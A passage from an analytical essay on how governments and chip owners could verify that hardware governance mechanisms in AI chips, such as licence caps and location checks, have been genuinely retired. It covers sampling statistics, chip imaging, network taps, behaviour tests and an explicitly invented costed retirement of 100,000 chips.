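| 5% | 59 | $1.8–2.4 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9–12 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90–120 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $0.9–1.2 billion |

Laboratory work would cost extra. The numbers are slightly lower for small fleets. If ten chips in a fleet of 10,000 were live, inspectors would still have to test about 2,590.

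These figures assume that the test never misses a live mechanism. If the test detected only half of them, as the first team did with the exchanged cells on the 28 nm chip, the inspector would need 598 chips instead of 299.

A clean sample is strong evidence against widespread cheating but only weak evidence against a small amount. If 1% of the chips were live, all 299 sampled chips would pass about one time in 20, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 20. An outsider who started at even odds would become about 95% confident that the vendor had not left 1% live. If only 0.1% were live, all 299 would pass about 74% of the time, so the ratio would be about 1.35 and the same outsider's confidence would rise from 50% to only about 57%.

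Owners may care even if the mechanism still works in only a very small share of chips. Thousands of chips often work together on one training run, and the run can stall when one of them stops. A few dozen chips with a working mechanism in the right data centre might be enough for sabotage, and a sample of 299 would probably miss them. A non-destructive test would make it affordable to check every chip.

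### Who chooses the sample

If the vendor picks the chips, it can hand over 299 that it knows are properly retired. All of them would pass whether the wider retirement was real or faked, so the likelihood ratio would be 1, however good the laboratory was.

The inspector has to draw the sample, and should do so only after the vendor has declared the full list of serial numbers and stated that every chip on it is retired. The two sides should draw the numbers by a method that neither controls, such as rolling dice in the same room. Witnesses should take those chips directly from the racks and keep them in sight or under seal until the test, so that nobody can swap them. Chips missing from the list can never be drawn, so factory records and outside delivery lists matter as much as the imaging.

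Buying a chip on the open market solves this problem for an owner, but not for a rival government. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on the forum of Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research group, considers how operators of secure processors could convince several other parties that their hardware contains no Trojans. The operator's own sampling is not enough, because the operator and the manufacturer could be colluding. The participants suggested some ideas but did not arrive at a protocol.

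Nobody can repeat the test on a destroyed chip, either. If the vendor's laboratory and the rival's disagree about what a chip contained, each can accuse the other of faking the images. Each government could avoid this by drawing its own sample of chips and using its own laboratory, at twice the cost. Inspectors would want spare chips in any case. According to *SoK*, a mistake in preparing a chip is often irreversible, and perfect results take several copies of the same chip.

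### What the vendor has to hand over

An inspector needs at least part of a chip's design to compare the chip with it. Puschner and colleagues showed that a small part can be enough. Their published data set, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, gives only the outline and position of each cell, with a code in place of its name. Dorschel and colleagues found every exchanged cell using these files. A vendor could give inspectors the same kind of files without revealing the wiring or what each cell does.

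This would satisfy someone who trusts the designer but suspects the factory, which is the situation both teams assumed. It would not satisfy an owner who suspects the vendor, because a hidden control could be in the design file itself and the chip would still match the file. That owner needs to know what the circuits do, so the vendor would have to share the full design, or the owner's engineers would have to reconstruct it from images, which nobody has publicly done for a whole AI chip. If rival governments had designed the security parts together, as flexHEG's designers suggest, they would already know what was in the file and would need the images only to check the factory.

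Legal restrictions also limit this work. Gehrmann and colleagues published their model but could not publish most of their images, and *SoK* found that researchers rarely release real chip images because of intellectual property rules. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) tries a workaround in which several laboratories train a shared recognition model without exchanging images. A retirement agreement would have to give inspectors an explicit right to disarm any self-destructing enclosure, dissect the chip and show the results to their own government.

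### Circuits that stay after a genuine retirement

A microscope shows a chip's structure, but not normally the firmware stored in a separate memory chip. Inspectors would have to check that firmware against the source code. Microscopy also cannot reveal copies of a signing key stored elsewhere.

Retiring the mechanism with an update or a fuse leaves its circuits in place, so an inspector who finds the Guarantee Processor on a retired chip can't tell from that whether it still works. At most, the retired chip would differ physically by a broken fuse. If the vendor declared the leftover circuits, inspectors could concentrate on anything not on the list.

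Images are more informative about new chips. A vendor that has promised to stop building the mechanism has to leave the Guarantee Processor out of its next model. The processor has its own memory and might be large enough for an infrared camera to find if it were still there. The camera can't find a location check, because the check needs no circuits of its own.

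## Checks that do not rely on the chip: a retirement of 100,000 chips worked through

Even if a camera cannot find a location check, the check still has to send a signed reply over the network, where the owner of the cable can record it. Several recent proposals apply this idea to whole data centres, measuring an AI chip's traffic or power with separate equipment so that nobody has to rely on the chip's own report. They are meant to check that a country is keeping to limits on AI. None appears to cover the end of a limit, but some of their methods would help verify a retirement.

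### Measuring chips from outside

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how two hostile governments could check which AI models run in each other's data centres without trusting each other's chips:

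1. Inspectors fit network taps, which copy passing data, to every cable connecting a group of servers to the outside.
2. The taps send the inspectors only a fingerprint of each batch of data. The owner keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner enters the matching data into a guarded computer room in the same building.
4. Three sets of computers, one that the owner trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party, run the same AI work again. They release a verdict only if they agree.

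The owner cannot substitute innocent data later, because its fingerprint would not match. Both sides have to inspect and trust only simple optical parts, such as glass splitters that send the same light down two fibres. Cankaya advises against trying to build processors that both rivals trust, since nuclear arms controllers spent three decades on this and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A small reporting chip that stayed on after a retirement would have to be about as simple as those.

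Cankaya calls the design a working draft, and nobody appears to have built the whole system. The aim is to fit it to existing chips within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the chips' cost and ideally less than 1%. Guards and cameras would have to watch the equipment constantly. Two related proposals are also at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a tap of this kind, and *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how much of the outgoing data cannot be predicted from a permitted computation.

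*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, covers a wider range of agreements. They judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre AI today but could within a few years of serious effort. One of their two methods uses the attestation features already in leading chips, and the other uses new network equipment much like Cankaya's. Both would send data to a neutral data centre that the two sides build and guard together. Harack and colleagues think the network equipment might take only several months to develop, while new on-chip mechanisms would take years to spread.

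Unlike a retired chip, taps could provide evidence that the other side kept to a cap until the agreed date. The inspectors would already hold the fingerprints from before that date, so the owner could not change that record. Equipment outside the chip is also easier to retire. Inspectors can unplug the taps and carry them out of the building while the owner watches, and they cannot bring them back without the owner's permission.

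Taps would be much less useful for finding a hidden off-switch. Cankaya assumes that cheating must stay hidden the whole time, so inspectors need to catch it only once. That assumption makes sense for a government secretly training a model for months, but a dormant switch sends nothing until somebody uses it, and after that its owner may no longer care about secrecy.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that it may be enough for governance hardware to show evidence of tampering, as with the IAEA's nuclear inspections, and that it does not have to be tamper-proof. A state with a good laboratory could alter one chip, but altering thousands would cost too much. The paper rates 20 mechanisms for readiness, with physical inspection usable now and flexHEG needing more research.

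The same standard would suit a retirement, because outsiders may accept a reversible step if they would notice the reversal. A fuse that inspectors can read would meet it. However, according to the paper, a backdoor added during design or manufacture is a more serious threat from states, because it would reach every chip in a production run. An owner who distrusts the vendor fears this kind of backdoor, which would leave no signs of tampering because it was there from the beginning.

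### Trying to provoke the old rules

Owners can also test a retired chip by putting it in situations where the old rules would have stopped it.

| Test | What a chip still under the rules would do | Why the test might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Let the licence lapse | Slow down or stop | The chip may count computations instead of days |
| Cut the network connection | Stop once it cannot renew its licence | It may have stored licences for months ahead |
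| Move the clock forward | Treat its licence as expired | It may keep its own time |
| Run work that the rules would have refused | Stop or refuse to start | The test may be smaller than the limit |

Some failures would be obvious. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. The paper also describes off-switches that count down an allowance as the chip works. A tester would learn nothing by leaving a chip with such a switch idle for a year, and would have to keep it busy until the largest possible allowance ran out.

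Testers should therefore also run every test on an unretired chip of the same model. If that chip passes too, the test does not work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how easily a broken check can look like a good result. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and built a monitor that raised an alarm when the current did not match the work the operator had declared. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

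Kimpson then trained the monitor on only one kind of permitted work, but included recordings of an idle chip when setting the alarm threshold. The idle recordings differed so much from that work that the threshold rose above the level of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have seen no alarms at all. Running some training openly exposed the fault, because the working monitor flagged all of it and the faulty one flagged only 0.17%.

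This precaution has limits. When Kimpson mixed a little training into the recordings that set the threshold, the monitor missed the best-disguised training but still flagged more than 99% of the undisguised training. Similarly, an unretired chip that slows down when its licence lapses shows that the test can detect a licence rule, but not that it can detect a secret switch.

Passing all four tests is strong evidence that the old rules are not running. But a control that waits for a secret message will also pass, because the testers do not know the message. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that the retirement is genuine, a 5% chance that the rules are still running, and a 15% chance that the vendor has kept such a control. Passing rules out the 5% case, which raises confidence in the retirement to about 84%, and repeating the tests would not raise it further.

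Testers can search for some simple triggers. If they suspect that a chip will lock itself on a particular date, they can step its clock through every day of the next ten years, which takes about 61 hours at a minute per day. This will not work on a chip that counts its own running hours.

### An invented retirement

This case is invented, and so are any costs given without a source. A vendor has sold 100,000 AI chips, 60,000 to data centres in its own country and 40,000 to data centres in a rival country. Each chip enforces a cap of 10,000 chips on any training run and needs a new licence every 90 days. The two governments jointly control the rules, and after five years they agree to end the cap.

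They planned for the retirement before the vendor sold any chips. On the agreed day they sign a final update that deletes the rules, removes the licence check and sets a fuse. The permanent start-up code reads the fuse and from then on will not load the mechanism.

The chips cost $35,000 each, or $3.5 billion in total. An hour of one chip's time is worth $3, and an inspector or engineer costs $1,000 a day.

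| Step | Claim it supports | Whom it mainly convinces | Cost | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records at manufacture | The retirement covers every chip | Both governments | $1 million | Chips the factory never recorded |
| Inventory | The retirement covers every chip | Both governments | $1.9 million | Chips on no list |
| Behaviour tests | The rules no longer run | Owners | $0.9 million | Dormant triggers |
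| Random samples | No update can bring the rules back, on any chip | The importing government | $2.3 million | A few hundred live chips, or a second hidden circuit |
| Key destruction | The signing keys are gone | Governments that held a share | $0.3 million | Other keys that could do the same job |
| Three watched years | The rules stay off | Owners and the importing government | $2.5–8.8 million | A switch saved for later |
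| Checks on new production | New chips lack the mechanism | Future buyers | $5 million per model | Circuits the reviewers missed |

The total is about $14 million to $20 million, or roughly 0.5% of what the chips cost. This excludes the cost of designing the fuse and the other preparations into the chip.

**Records at manufacture.** As each chip leaves the factory, both governments receive its serial number, its public key, the fingerprint of its firmware and a photograph of a dab of glitter glued over its label. Harack and colleagues mention glitter as a low-tech way to identify chips, and it works because the random pattern is hard to reproduce. At $10 a chip, recording all 100,000 costs $1 million.

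The factory also has to keep its rejects so that outsiders can count them instead of estimating the share of chips that worked. If 80% of the chips worked, there would be 25,000 rejects to count.

**Inventory.** In the month before the retirement, each government sends inspectors to the other's data centres. They mainly look for missing chips, which somebody might have freed from the cap early. With eight chips to a server and two inspectors spending half an hour on each server, the inspection takes about 1,560 inspector-days. Losing an hour of work on every chip adds $300,000 to the cost.

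Inspectors also have to watch for fakes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men shipped servers to China illegally and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. In the invented case, inspectors therefore switch on the servers and ask randomly chosen chips to sign a fresh message. This check relies on the chip to prove its identity, but not to describe its firmware.

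Broken chips also need tracking. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study in which a computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, owners of 100,000 chips would replace about 2,250 in five years. Unless the owners hand the broken ones over for counting, a government could hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

**Behaviour tests.** The day before the retirement, each country tries to start a training run on 12,000 chips, and the chips block it. The day after, the same run works. Running the test for six hours each day in both countries costs about $860,000 in total. The blocked run shows that the test can detect the cap, and it shows each government that the other's cap was still in force, at least on those chips.

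The licence test costs nothing. The governments stop issuing licences, so the last one expires within 90 days. Any chip that still checks for a licence will then slow down or stop during ordinary work, and its owner will notice. This tests the whole fleet, but each government learns directly only about chips in its own country.

**Random samples.** The importing government draws 300 chips from each country, since a single sample from the whole fleet could miss a problem confined to one country. It also samples the vendor's home country because a partial retirement is easier to undo.

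Engineers spend a day on each chip. They copy its firmware, compare it with a version they compiled themselves, and measure the fuse through contacts on the package. They also cut open the area around the fuse on ten chips from each country to confirm that the contacts lead to the fuse and that the fuse controls the mechanism. The destroyed chips are worth $700,000, and the laboratory work costs another $1 million. Even if every tested chip passes, each country could still easily have a few hundred chips with a working mechanism.

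**Key destruction.** Before the first sale, the two governments and a neutral state created the update key together in five shares, any four of which can sign an update. Each government holds two shares and the neutral state holds one, so either government can make the key unusable by destroying its own two. A year after the final update, all three destroy their shares in front of witnesses. The five ceremonies, each taking a dozen people a week, cost $300,000 in total.

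Companies in a third country still have to trust one of the two governments, and everyone depends on the chip's permanent code to stop the vendor's ordinary key from restoring the rules.

The governments provide for three years of inspections in a separate agreement so that the inspection rights do not lapse with the cap, as New START's lapsed with its limits. Each year the importing government requests 300 chips from each country at short notice and repeats the non-destructive tests, for $600,000. Avellar and Grunewald propose similar requests for catching smugglers, with 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A chip already moved abroad would be unlikely to arrive in time.

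Owners also put taps on 1,000 chips in each country and look for traffic that the declared work does not explain, such as licence requests. If taps cost 1% to 10% as much as the hardware, the range Cankaya hopes for, tapping all 100,000 chips would cost $35 million to $350 million, and tapping 2,000 would cost $0.7 million to $7 million. Occasionally, an engineer plugs in an old chip that never received the final update, without telling the people monitoring the traffic. If they miss its licence requests, their earlier failure to find any is weak evidence that the mechanism has been retired.

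**Checks on new production.** Twenty engineers spend a year on each new model, reading its design and firmware and dissecting a few chips. Harack and colleagues expect chip companies and their governments to resist outside scrutiny of production because it could expose trade secrets. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so an outsider could still suspect that the dissected chips differ from the ones on sale. These checks must continue as long as the vendor makes AI chips.

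### What the governments had to arrange before the first sale

Nobody could add four of these preparations once the chips were in use:

- **The factory records.** The vendor could write a complete history later, but outsiders would have only its word that the history was true.
- **The shared key.** If the vendor had created the key alone, it could have kept a copy before splitting it.
- **The fuse, its outside contacts and the permanent start-up code.** These are part of the silicon and the package.
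- **The limit on the vendor's ordinary key.** The permanent code has to enforce this too, or a routine security fix could reinstall the mechanism.

The vendor also needs to make its firmware builds reproducible from the beginning, to avoid repeating HCSEC's years with Huawei's code.

After the sale, the governments could still negotiate the inventory, behaviour tests, samples, watched period and checks on new production, but most of these would provide less evidence. Inspectors would have no independent list to compare with the inventory and no retirement fuse to read in the samples.

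Suppose the vendor had made none of these preparations and announced the retirement with an ordinary software update. Owners could still run the behaviour tests and find that the rules were off. They could also tap their own cables, and either refuse later updates or have their own engineers read each one first. This might be enough for an owner worried only about the old rules. An owner worried about a dormant switch would remain about 84% confident, as in the earlier example, because none of these checks would find the switch.

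The importing government could count the chips in its own country from customs and delivery records and require its companies to hold back suspicious updates. It would have to keep doing this for as long as the chips were in use, since the vendor could sign a new version of the mechanism at any time. It could check chips in the vendor's country only if invited, and even then it could not determine when the vendor had removed the mechanism.

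If the mechanism were a location check, outsiders could also see whether the servers that time the replies had been shut down. But reopening them would not cost much. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network, and less than $1 million to develop the firmware. These sums are small compared with the fleet's $3.5 billion value, so they would do little to deter a government that wanted the check back.

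The importing government's surest remaining remedy would be to replace the chips and insist on the four preparations in the next contract. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act in its current form, the first chips with location checks will probably go on sale without those preparations, because the bill has no retirement procedure.
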